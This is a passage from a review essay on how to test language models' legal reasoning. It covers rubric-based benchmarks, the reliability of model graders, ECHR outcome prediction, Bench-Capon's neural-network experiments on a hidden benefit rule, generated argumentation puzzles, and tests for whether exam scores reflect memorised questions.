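The best models now meet about 19 criteria in 20 but fail roughly three tasks in four. The misses seem to be concentrated in some tasks, because if Gemini 4 Argon's misses were independent and each task had 60 criteria, it would pass only about 10% of tasks.

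The two testers use different graders, so their scores are not comparable with each other, and neither set is strictly comparable with the May results. Harvey has also corrected the private tasks, removing 17 criteria that no answer could meet. Because an answer must meet every criterion to pass, up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass before the correction.

Artificial Analysis made a more important change with Harvey's help. It now checks each document against the client's files and gives no credit for a task if the model invented something that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. This explains the last row of the table. Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it made 1.68 serious inventions per task, against 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A rubric lists what a document should contain, so a grader who checks only the rubric can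 miss a false statement that no criterion rules out.

### Grading the reasons at the European Court of Human Rights

Older programs predicted this court's rulings from word patterns and gave no reasons. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 for both a prediction and a written assessment. For each of 30 recent cases about freedom of expression, they gave the model the Court's summary of the facts and national law and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. In these cases the Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

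GPT-5.4 worked from one of three prompts. The first did not mention the four steps, the second gave an expert's description of them, and the third had the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students and three model graders (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then compared the assessments with the Court's own reasoning and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. The results below cover the 22 cases that the students rated.

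| Prompt | Correct forecasts | Students' rating | Model graders' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 82% | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert's steps | 77% | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Official guide | 77% | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always answer "violation" | 77% | – | – |

The forecasts are not evidence of legal skill, because a program that always answered "violation" would have been as accurate, to within one case. The ratings differed between prompts, and students and model graders ranked the prompts in the same order. Ratings and forecasts were almost uncorrelated (0.08), and the assessments behind wrong forecasts were about as comprehensive as those behind right ones. This suggests that counting correct outcomes would have missed what the expert's advice improved, which is an argument for grading the writing.

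Raina and colleagues call the reasoning structurally complete but shallow. The students' average ratings, around 4 out of 5, are more favorable, and the criticism rests more on individual cases. In one, a Turkish prison had withheld photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopied pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. It also gave only a vague answer on whether the interference was lawful, perhaps because it relied on a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. The model was at some disadvantage on lawfulness, because only the Court knew that the parties did not dispute it.

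The sample is small, and roughly half the cases could have been in GPT-5.4's training data.

### How far graders agree

The case for grading finished work depends on how well graders agree. The German markers who differed by more than six points out of 18 on the same answer are not unusual. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. By a standard formula, if one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For ten such graders this gives 0.93, which is encouraging for Volokh's panel of ten if retired judges agree about opinions as well as the professors agreed about essays.

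Model graders are cheaper than human graders but can be badly inaccurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates write a judgment in the written part and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. The official committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8. GPT-4o gave the same judgments 88, 90 and 85, even though it had the official criteria and the correct analysis.

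GPT-4o and the committee gave similar scores for language and style but very different ones for law. For the use of legal provisions, worth up to 30 points, the committee gave all three models zero and GPT-4o gave all three 28. The models had cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply. The committee admitted that the better judgments had looked sound at first, and one remark was that GPT-4.1's "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Volokh's retired judges could also mistake such judgments for sound ones if they read quickly.

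This evidence comes from one exam case and one grader that is now old. The human marking may also have been flawed. Karp and colleagues report that the committee faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one.

Other studies have had mixed results. In *CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and paralegals marked judicial reasoning written by AI systems, and they agreed least about whether the arguments were valid. Model graders were also inconsistent in judging validity. Claude 3.7's validity marks correlated with the human marks at 0.81 when GPT-4o had argued for the side that lost in court, and at zero when GPT-4o had argued for the side that won. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, GPT-5.4-mini was an adequate substitute for an expert in marking solutions written by people,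 but not in marking solutions written by models, which is the kind of marking benchmarks require.

The European Court study seems to show the same weakness. Its three model graders agreed with one another much more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09 on comprehensiveness), but each correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because nearly all the students' ratings were 4s and 5s, so there was little variation to agree on. By the formula above, the average of three raters with a reliability of 0.09 has a reliability of only 0.23. Even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at no more than about 0.48, the square root of 0.23.

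### Better rubrics and more graders

Defenders of graded work reply that these failures come mostly from vague criteria and single graders. The Polish criteria were general, such as whether the judgment used applicable laws. Nagl finds that writing a rubric for the particular task improves agreement between model and human graders more than anything else. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers who marked issue by issue agreed very well with each other, and model graders agreed with the lawyers more when marking this way than when using a coarse rating scale. The remaining errors often favoured the models being graded, because the graders accepted a legal concept that was similar to the right one but wrong. Using the rubrics in *LexRubric* (2026), a model and three legal experts agreed on 79% of individual items.

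A rubric helps graders agree only on the points it covers. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Everyone gave similar marks to the ten answers for which the rubric was clear. The other five reached the right result without citing the decisive statute, which the rubric did not address. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models roughly agreed with the majority. A developer who picked the model that best matched the examiners would get the majority's reading of the rubric and lose the minority's.

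The other remedy is to use several graders. *Magis-Bench* (2026) averages marks from four models that aren't told which model wrote the answer, and both independent versions of Harvey's benchmark average two or three graders. Averaging reduces the effect of one grader's quirks, but not of errors the graders share.

Averaging graders' verdicts also works badly with the all-criteria rule. Suppose a memo is perfect but a grader wrongly fails 2% of criteria at random. The memo would pass all 57 criteria in the Crestview task only 32% of the time, and averaging the verdicts of three such graders still gives 32%. If the graders instead took a majority vote on each criterion, the memo would pass about 93% of the time. Some of the failures on Harvey's benchmark may therefore be the graders' mistakes, though a lenient grader who overlooks a real omission raises scores.

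A harder problem for rubrics is a good answer that their writers did not expect. German law forbids an examiner to mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, and Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders accept such solutions. An unexpected answer can at least persuade a human panel. Some evidence also supports Volokh's proposal to compare documents directly. Nagl cites an experiment with answers written at three levels of quality, in which comparing the answers in pairs recovered the attorneys' ranking better than rubric scores did.

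## The case for tests built from formal models of legal argument

Many researchers in AI and Law prefer to work out the right answer before anyone reads the language model's. Graders of legal writing have to judge both whether the law in an answer is correct and whether the conclusion follows from it. Prakken separates these questions. He leaves an argument's premises to lawyers, but treats the soundness of the step from premises to conclusion as a matter of logic and argumentation theory, which his field's formal models cover. A tester can give a language model the premises, ask for the conclusion or the counterarguments, and compare the reply with what a formal model computes.

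Part of the appeal is that older legal programs were easier to check. Experts could separately inspect a program's hand-entered knowledge, its reasoning method and its output, which was in an unambiguous formal language. With a language model, they usually have only the output, in ordinary prose that can be vague.

### What the early studies tested

Prakken (2024), in *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, reviewed thirteen papers that tested language models on legal tasks. For each paper, he asked which reasoning ability it tested, according to what model of reasoning, and whether it tested that ability directly or through a proxy. He also looked at how it worded the prompts, how systematic the scoring was, and what it compared.

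Some of the papers had no standard for reasoning. In two, the researchers had ChatGPT draft legal documents and gave their own opinion of the results. Trozze and colleagues were more systematic, and had mock jurors read complaints in cryptocurrency cases. The jurors found the allegations proven 88% of the time when a lawyer had written the complaint and 80% of the time when ChatGPT had. ChatGPT did well at persuasion, but the researchers had not checked whether the complaints were well reasoned.

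Prakken calls the grade in the exam studies only a rough proxy for reasoning, since it also reflects knowledge of the law. Correct answers may also come with poor reasoning. Kang and colleagues gave ChatGPT legal scenarios for which they had worked solutions, and people marked its answers by the kind of rubric law schools use. ChatGPT did rather well when it only had to answer yes or no, but its reasoning was poor.

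Other papers test reasoning directly, but almost all of them test only deductive rule application. The model gets a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows" and some facts, and draws the conclusion. Jiang and Yang, for example, explained this pattern to GPT-3 and asked it to match short stories to one of eight crimes. It was right 68.5% of the time, against 64.5% when they asked for the judgment without the explanation. The stories apparently all came from convictions, so GPT-3 never had to consider whether the accused was innocent. None of the studies required a model to identify the legal issue itself.

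The study closest to what Prakken wants is by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who tested GPT-3 on American tax law. Because GPT-3 might have seen the real statutes in training, they also wrote artificial ones out of meaningless terms, with two or three conditions per rule and chains of two or three rules. GPT-3 scored between 38% and 74% on the real statutes, depending on the prompt, and did worse on the artificial ones, although their logic was simple. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the method is still useful because a model can't have been trained on a newly invented statute.

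Lawyers and AI and Law researchers agree that legal reasoning involves more than deductively applying rules. Prakken gives the example of a computer system for handling benefit claims. The law barred late applications unless the applicant had a "reasonable excuse", and the system's designers decided that anyone up to seven days late had one and anyone later did not. A computer can apply that rule perfectly, but a judge would want to know why the applicant was late. Suppose a court has already excused an applicant who was ill, and the next one is late because her child was ill. Deciding her case requires arguing about whether the two cases are alike, and perhaps about whether family life matters more than efficient administration.

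When the rules are clear, a conventional program would get a perfect score on a formalised version of the task, so most of the direct studies tested language models on something computers could already do. Prakken suggests judging what language models write against the field's richer models, which cover comparing cases, weighing values and handling conflicting arguments.

The review covers models from 2022 to 2024, and some of its criticism no longer applies, because *LEXam* and the newer rubrics spell out the expected reasoning. But each rubric covers only one question. It has no general rule for, for example, when a difference between two cases counts as a distinction, so somebody has to decide that again for every task.

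### A network that ignored the pension age

AI and Law researchers distrust outcome scores partly because of an experiment from long before ChatGPT. In Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, the question was whether a neural network could learn a legal rule from decided cases alone. A neural network is a program that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs match the examples it sees, and language models are very large ones. Bench-Capon invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital, because he could judge what a network had learned only if he knew the rule himself. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

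- be of pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men;
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
- be married to the patient;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three networks of different depths on 2,400 cases generated by a program. Half of the claimants were eligible. The program divided the other 1,200 into six equal groups, made each group fail a particular condition, and filled in everything else at random. Each case also contained 52 irrelevant facts. The networks got between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new cases right.

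He then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks approved claimants of almost any age, even small children, regardless of sex. The third responded somewhat to age and sex, but its age threshold was far too low. All three ignored the distance condition. They were right 99% of the time even though they effectively treated two of the six conditions as met.

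Because the program filled in the other facts at random, most ineligible claimants failed several conditions. Suppose a network has learned four of the six conditions and treats the other two as met. It correctly rejects the 800 claimants designed to fail one of the four. That leaves 400, and if a randomly filled-in condition fails half the time, the first learned condition rules out 200 of them, the next 100, then 50, then 25. The network wrongly accepts only 25 claimants out of 2,400, which gives a score of about 99%. One half is a cautious assumption, since 26 of the 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible forms of a random contributions record fail.

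When Bench-Capon tested the networks on cases in which each ineligible claimant failed only one condition, their scores fell to between 72% and 77%. If half the claimants in those cases were eligible, a network that had fully learned four conditions and ignored two would have scored 83%, so the networks had probably not fully learned the other four either.

He then retrained the networks on cases of this harder kind. The deepest one never learned to classify them well. The other two scored about 98% on the harder test and now set the pension ages for men and women the correct five years apart, although both ages were still 15 years too low. On the original test they scored 99.25% and 99%, almost exactly as before, so that test could not distinguish a network that ignored age from one that used it.

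Bench-Capon found the fault only because he knew the rule. The weights didn't reveal it, and someone who had only the decided cases would have had no reason to suspect that two conditions were missing. He also considered whether real cases would resemble his easier or his harder set. People tend to apply for a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real refusals may often depend on one or two conditions, as in the harder set. But he did not think this argument was conclusive.

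### Testing one condition at a time

Almost thirty years later, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, to see whether old methods or too little data had caused the result. They also built a separate test set for each suspect condition, which Bench-Capon had only sketched. In the age test, for example, every claimant meets the other five conditions, so the right answer depends only on age and sex. The table shows the average accuracy of their simplest network over 50 runs.

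| Training cases | Ordinary test | Ineligible claimants fail one condition | Only age and sex matter | Only distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, most ineligible claimants failing several conditions | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 of the same kind | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, ineligible claimants failing exactly one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half of the cases in the distance test are eligible, so the 50.1% is what a network would get by ignoring distance and always answering yes. Twenty times as much training data helped only a little. Changing which cases the network was trained on helped far more, and again its score on the ordinary test hardly changed. When Steging and colleagues cut the rule down to the age and distance conditions, the networks learned both almost perfectly. This suggests that they could learn these conditions but had not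 needed them to score well under the full rule.

The team also tried a real rule, the conditions under which Dutch law makes someone pay for the damage caused by a wrongful act. They wrote it as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and in 112 of them the person must pay. Networks trained on only 500 cases were 98% to 99% accurate on an ordinary test. But they largely ignored imputability, the requirement that the act be attributable to the person, for instance because he was at fault. In cases where only imputability was missing, the deepest networks gave an average output of 0.875, where 1 means that the person must pay and the correct answer was 0. (The accuracy scores on the same test set imply that the networks got between half and three-quarters of these cases wrong, which is less extreme but still poor.)

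The likely reason is again that the condition rarely decides a case on its own. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to pay fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 cases, half of them without a duty to pay, would contain about four such cases.

Steging and colleagues turned this into a general method, which they compare to how programmers test each part of their software separately. A tester first checks that a system is accurate, then uses knowledge of the law to write test sets that each target one element of the rule, and finally looks at the results on each set. The method doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so a tester could apply it to a language model. It requires somebody to know the rule, and the team gives no procedure for writing the test sets.

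The experiments show that a high score on a natural-looking mix of cases is weak evidence that a system uses the whole rule. A case that fails one condition usually fails others too, so a system can overlook one and still reach the right answer. Because the networks tested were small and learned only from artificial cases, while language models are trained on the statutes and a great deal of commentary, the results don't establish that language models ignore legal conditions.

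### Predicting a decision and justifying it

The best-known attempt to predict real judgments had a similar problem. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 judgments about three rights: freedom from torture, a fair trial, and respect for private and family life. Their program counted the most frequent words and phrases of up to four words in each judgment, excluding the part that announces the result. From these counts and from groups of related phrases, it learned to tell violations from non-violations. It was right 79% of the time on average, and newspapers soon asked whether computers would replace judges.

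Prakken called this hype. The researchers had picked equal numbers of cases with and without violations, so a coin toss would have been right half the time. The program also could not give legal grounds for its predictions. A later system of the same kind relied most on phrases such as "the district prosecutor".

The program also read judgments that the Court had already written, because the researchers could not get the original applications, so "predict" overstates what it did. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might have worded its summary of the facts to fit the outcome, but thought this unlikely to matter much, since the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established. They also found that the facts section predicted outcomes best, and took this as support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less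 to legal rules. But the facts section would also predict outcomes well if the outcome had influenced its wording.

Prakken and his colleague Floris Bex have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a program that was right every time. Judges have to justify their decisions on legal grounds, not predict them, and as Prakken puts it, "A statistical prediction is not a legal argument." Suppose a criminal court thinks it relevant that a defendant would lose his job if he went to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so a program trained on past sentences may find that the defendant's address predicts his sentence. But a judge could not justify imprisoning him and sparing his accomplice on the grounds that he lives in the Bronx and his accomplice lives on the Upper East Side.

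Prakken concludes that programs meant to help judges or lawyers with individual cases should argue rather than predict. This seems right for judges but too strong for lawyers, because a client deciding whether to settle has good reason to want an accurate forecast, wherever it comes from. He does think prediction could help scholars discover improper influences on judges, such as their political preferences.

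Language models do give reasons, so the same complaint does not fully apply to them. But a tester who checks only whether a model reached the court's result is still scoring it as a predictor.

### Three properties of a good test

Outcome scores on a fixed collection of cases can mislead. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) instead want a test to have items that vary each time, adjustable difficulty, and one formally defined answer per item. Their own test is a set of puzzles about witnesses. In one, Alice says that the train is late, and Bob says that Alice is lying. The instructions are to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. Nobody has accused Bob of lying, so the model should believe him and should not believe Alice's statement that the train is late.

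Generating new questions deals with contamination, since developers can train on any fixed, published set. A program generates the witness puzzles from 474 names and 90 statements. A puzzle with just two witnesses therefore has 90 × 474 × 473 versions, or about 20 million, so there is little point in memorising them.

New names don't change a puzzle's structure, however, so a model could still learn a shortcut. If Alice is the first witness and each later witness accuses the one before, Alice is believable exactly when the number of witnesses is odd, and a model can answer by counting them. Steging and colleagues therefore also made puzzles in which several lines of accusation lead back to Alice, so the total number of witnesses no longer determines the answer.

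Adjustable difficulty deals with saturation, which occurs when a test no longer separates the best models. LegalBench has nearly reached that point. Writing a harder exam takes experts' time, but a tester can make the witness puzzles harder by adding witnesses. Five witnesses can accuse one another in 5 different patterns of this kind, and fifteen can do so in 135. The tester can also see at what size a model starts to fail, which is more informative than a single score. Many models in the 2025 study struggled even with short puzzles, but those models are now old and the team expected newer ones to do better, so the ability to make the puzzles harder matters.

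Tests with formally defined answers avoid disputes about marking. In the witness puzzles, the correct answer follows from the instructions and a mathematical definition of which arguments survive attack, so no human grader is needed.

The formally defined answer doesn't have to be who wins, so a test can still cover the questions lawyers spend their time on, which have good arguments on both sides. HYPO and CATO, two programs that AI and Law researchers built to argue from precedents, work out which past cases each side can cite and how the other side can distinguish them. A tester can ask a language model for those arguments and check them, even if the case could go either way.

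A tester who generates the cases also controls every fact in them, and so can include, for each condition, cases where it alone decides the outcome. Bench-Capon's first test lacked such cases. But generating cases doesn't show how a model reaches its answers, and Steging and colleagues say they judge only the output. There is also a dispute about whether puzzles like theirs measure legal skill at all.

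## Whether exam scores reflect recall

Models that do well on bar-style exams may be remembering the questions and answers, or they may be remembering only the law, which human candidates have to remember too. Critics of exam scores often don't distinguish between the two.

If a model does well on an exam because it recalls the questions, its score should fall when a tester changes the names, citations or wording of a question but not the law behind it. Its score should also fall on questions about invented law, because nobody has written about that law. And a model that has only memorised exams should do no better than other models on real cases. Researchers have tested each of these predictions.

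### Statutes that nobody has read

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) first tested GPT-3 on SARA, a collection of nine sections of the US tax code and short cases about taxpayers. In each case, GPT-3 had to say whether a statement followed from the facts and the law. With the relevant section in the prompt, it got 71 of 100 cases right at best. With the same prompt but without the section, it got 38, fewer than the 50 or so expected from guessing.

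GPT-3 had clearly been trained on text from the tax code, since it could identify eight of the nine sections from their text alone. But when the team asked it to recite 530 sections of federal law, it reproduced none of them word for word.

To rule out memory, researchers tested GPT-3 on artificial statutes. One defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or any parkinse, and its next two subsections define those terms in the same way. Alexis is a portle, which is a kind of parkinse. The subsection defining "soultratessly" does not apply to her, but GPT-3 answered that it did. GPT-3 got 78% of the simplest questions right, and between 66% and 77% when the statutes had more alternatives or longer chains of definitions.

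GPT-3 scored higher on invented statutes (78%) than on real ones (71%), although Prakken summarises the results as GPT-3 doing even worse on the invented ones. The two tasks are also too different to compare. The invented questions involve one fact, no exceptions and no arithmetic, so it is surprising that GPT-3 missed so many.

In one batch of 9,000 questions, GPT-3 hardly ever erred when the right answer was "yes", but it wrongly said "yes" to 2,204 of the 4,500 questions whose answer was "no". Its accuracy also depended on phrasing. It scored 77% when asked whether a section was "applicable to" Alexis, and 52% when asked whether she was a rolang "as per" the section.

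Two worked examples raised GPT-3's score on the simplest statutes to 100%, although the examples always concerned a different subsection from the question. This suggests that the model had partly misunderstood the question. It still got only 81% on the most complicated statutes.

Later models do much better on SARA, but it has been online since 2020. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used a quiz to estimate how much of it each model had seen. Each question presented a SARA item among several close paraphrases and asked which was the original. They put the original in a position that the model tended to avoid, and corrected for chance. If a model chose that position 10% of the time when no original was present, and 55% of the time when the original was there, its contamination score would be (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 50%.

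The table shows these estimates alongside the models' scores on yes-or-no cases that involve numbers. The last three columns give the scores after the team changed figures in the cases, in the statutes, or in both.

| Model | Estimated contamination | Original | New cases | New statutes | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67–73% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
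| Claude Opus 4 | 60–63% | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47–57% | 97% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31–37% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination inflated the newer models' scores. Consistent with this, the two least contaminated models' scores did not fall at all. But Claude Opus 4 has a higher contamination estimate than GPT-5.1 and held up much better when both the cases and the statutes were new. The new items may also be harder, because where the team changed the cases, the false statements give a tax bill only 1% to 5% away from the right one, so a rough calculation is no longer enough to rule them out.

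A second task avoids this problem because the model has to calculate the exact tax. Scores mostly fell less on this task. GPT-5 went from 80% on the original cases to 74% when both cases and statutes were new, and GPT-5.1 went from 82% to 66%. Paraphrasing the cases that need no arithmetic made little difference, and GPT-5 scored 90% before and after.

The 74% seems to me the most informative of these numbers.

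No model can have memorised the tax Alice owes under a statute whose figures the testers had just made up. Recall may explain some of the newer models' lead on the original cases, but not most of their success on the altered ones.

### Fictitious citations

American judges often cite a case and summarise its holding in brackets. In the CaseHOLD benchmark, a model sees a passage from a judgment with one of these summaries removed, and must pick the right one from five options. The passages come from published opinions, which are probably in the models' training data, so a model might answer by associating the case name with its holding.

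Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested for recall on all 5,314 questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage with made-up case names, dates, page numbers and courts, and left the legal discussion unchanged. The median rewrite took 91 single-character edits, about 10% of the passage. GPT-4o's score, an average that balances wrong and missed answers, fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

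Arvin takes this as some reassurance that the model wasn't reciting case law, but not as conclusive evidence. The new names remove the most obvious cue for a memorised answer, but about 90% of the passage is unchanged, so a model that had memorised the surrounding text could still recognise it. The other 12% of answers, roughly 640 questions, did change, and it is hard to say why without a comparison with some other harmless edit.

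Passing this test doesn't require much reasoning either. In one of Arvin's examples, the passage discusses Coast Guard searches "on the high seas", and only the correct option mentions the high seas. All eight models he tested chose it.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, made a similar change on a much smaller sample, replacing the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe". Between 0% and 21.7% of answers changed, depending on the model. They note that the passage may contain enough information to choose the holding without the citation. If so, models that keep the same answers don't need to remember the precedent, but the question also doesn't test whether they can use one.

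Changes of wording can have larger effects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the law questions in *MMLU*, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions used indirect references. It attributes the fall to familiarity with the original phrasing. Indirect wording can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen it, so some of the fall may not be due to memory.

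### Knowing the law and applying it

Memory of the law itself is easier to measure. For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected all 306 Chinese national statutes, including earlier versions. They gave ten models the text of a provision and asked for its article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, identified the right article only 58.8% of the time, and paragraphs and subparagraphs were much harder to identify.

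The same models then analysed 254 guiding cases, which China's Supreme People's Court publishes as examples for other courts. Two of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, graded the analyses against the court's reasoning. Across the ten models, the grades had a correlation of 0.61 with recall of articles and 0.70 with recall of paragraphs.

Models that have memorised more legal text could give better answers because they imitate it, or because they need to know the statutes to reason about the cases. The task is closed-book, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would do badly without that knowledge. Xu and colleagues take the second view and call knowledge necessary but insufficient. Doubao was best at finding articles but came seventh in the case analysis, while GPT-4.1 came fourth despite being far behind the Chinese models on recall.

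The correlation is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. With only ten models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The grading rubric includes accuracy of legal knowledge, so some of the correlation is built in. The guiding cases are public, so models trained on more Chinese legal text may have seen both the statutes and the court's reasoning.

Zubaer and colleagues found an even stronger link between recitation and essay scores in German law, but the same doubts apply. A better way to separate the two explanations is to put the statutes in the prompt and see whether the models that recite best still write the best answers. If they don't, the original link probably reflected knowledge of the statutes.

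### From exams to real cases

*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares exams with casework most directly. Its exam track has 861 questions, 603 of them American and the rest from China, the United Kingdom and Australia. GPT-5.5 marked each answer from 0 to 4 against a reference answer, and the team converted the marks to a 100-point scale.

The real-case track comes from 56 Chinese judgments, which the team stripped of names and split into 138 legal issues. For each issue, a model had to write one short analysis supporting the court's treatment and another opposing it, so remembering the outcome helps much less. The prompt gave the facts but not the authorities the court had cited. GPT-5.5 scored each analysis on whether the cited law was relevant, whether the answer kept to its assigned side and the given facts, and whether the conclusion followed.

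Across 28 models, average exam scores and average case scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.817 and a Spearman correlation of 0.708. Pearson measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while Spearman compares only the models' rankings. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.56 to 0.93 for Pearson and 0.40 to 0.89 for Spearman.

Some models with nearly the same exam score performed very differently on the cases. The last column shows the average mark two practising lawyers gave the models' answers to ten of the 276 case prompts.

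| Model | Exams | Real cases | Real cases, lawyers' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 88.0 | 92.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.2 | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.8 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 74.4 | 81.7 | 72.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 70.8 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash came third on the exams. On the cases, GPT-5.5 as grader ranked it joint fifteenth, but the lawyers ranked it fourth. GPT-5.5 put two versions of itself first and second, while the lawyers put GPT-5.5 High ninth. The grader didn't see the models' names, but Han and colleagues accept that it may still favor answers written in its own style. Its marks on individual answers correlated with human marks at 0.91 for the exams and only 0.31 for the cases, so some of the disagreement between the exam and case rankings probably comes from the grader.

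The lawyers' sample is too small to settle the question, but the models' mistakes in the cases are informative. In one case, a patient who had sued over medical treatment wanted a second expert appraisal, and the models had to defend the court's refusal. Qwen3 235B wrote that the first appraisers had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms, which the prompt did not say. Such judgments usually contain a sentence like this, and an exam marker looking for the right rule could easily miss that it was unsupported.

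### What a correlation across models can show

A correlation of 0.817 between model averages can't be used to detect score inflation that all the models share. If every model got ten of its exam points from remembered answers, subtracting those points would leave the correlation unchanged. If only one of the 28 models had memorised the exams, it would sit off the line, but the overall correlation might barely change.

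The correlation also predicts a single model's performance only roughly. A straight line fitted to the 28 pairs of scores predicts a model's case score with a standard error of nearly seven points, which is about the gap between eighth and twenty-first place on the cases.

Weak models account for much of the correlation. Recalculated from the published scores, it is 0.72 without the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and only about 0.25 among the 14 models with the best exam scores. Scores in that group are close together, which lowers any correlation, but a law firm would be choosing among these models. Exams seem to separate poor models from good ones much better than they rank the good ones.

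The result is evidence against the idea that exam scores reflect only memorised questions. American exam questions predicted performance on Chinese cases about as well as Chinese ones did (0.820 against 0.788), and remembering a Virginia bar question does not help with a Chinese medical dispute. The scores probably move together because some models are better at most things. Han and colleagues checked this for 14 of the models with C-Eval, a general knowledge test in Chinese. C-Eval scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the case scores. Without Llama 3.1 8B, that correlation fell to −0.52, while the correlation for Chinese law exams was still 0.62. Legal exams may therefore measure something more specific than general ability, though 13 models is a very small sample.

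### Tests that would settle it

Han and colleagues admit that their exam questions may be in the models' training data, and suggest collecting new ones after a model is finished. A model could not have memorized the new questions, but it could still remember the law they cover. To rule that out too, a tester could use a statute passed after the model's training ended and include its text in the prompt, since the model would not otherwise know what the statute says. The tester would also have to turn off web search and know when training stopped, and each exam would be useful only until newer models had trained on it.

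Matched pairs can test for recall even when the law is familiar. *PROSE* (2026) gives instructions for generating pairs of criminal cases, one guilty and one innocent, that differ in a single element of the offence. The innocent version must describe the same events and can't introduce self-defence, mental disorder or the defendant's age. A model that recognises the case and repeats the remembered verdict for both versions will get exactly one right.

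A model could still do well on such pairs by changing its answer whenever it notices an edit, which was a worry with GPT-5.2's results on Chinese criminal cases. *HOLogicBench* (2026) controls for this. For each of 138 legal cases, it includes one version in which a single changed fact reverses the decision and another in which a single changed fact does not. A proof-checking program confirms both.

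A tester could combine the two approaches by writing such sets of cases under a statute passed after the model was trained. The model could not have memorized the verdicts or any commentary on the law, and if it changed its answer after every edit, it would get the controls wrong.

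## Tests of case comparison with factors

A model can't rely on a remembered verdict if a tester makes up two cases and asks how they differ. But the tester needs a rule for which differences matter. AI and Law researchers wrote such rules in the 1980s and 1990s for programs that generated arguments about trade secrets, and two studies from 2025 used them to test language models.

### HYPO

Courts often treat cases as alike even when their facts look very different. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes a line of cases in which courts compared a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn to a car. All of them were dangerous without looking dangerous, and that similarity mattered for the legal point at issue. A program that matched cases on their everyday facts would miss this similarity.

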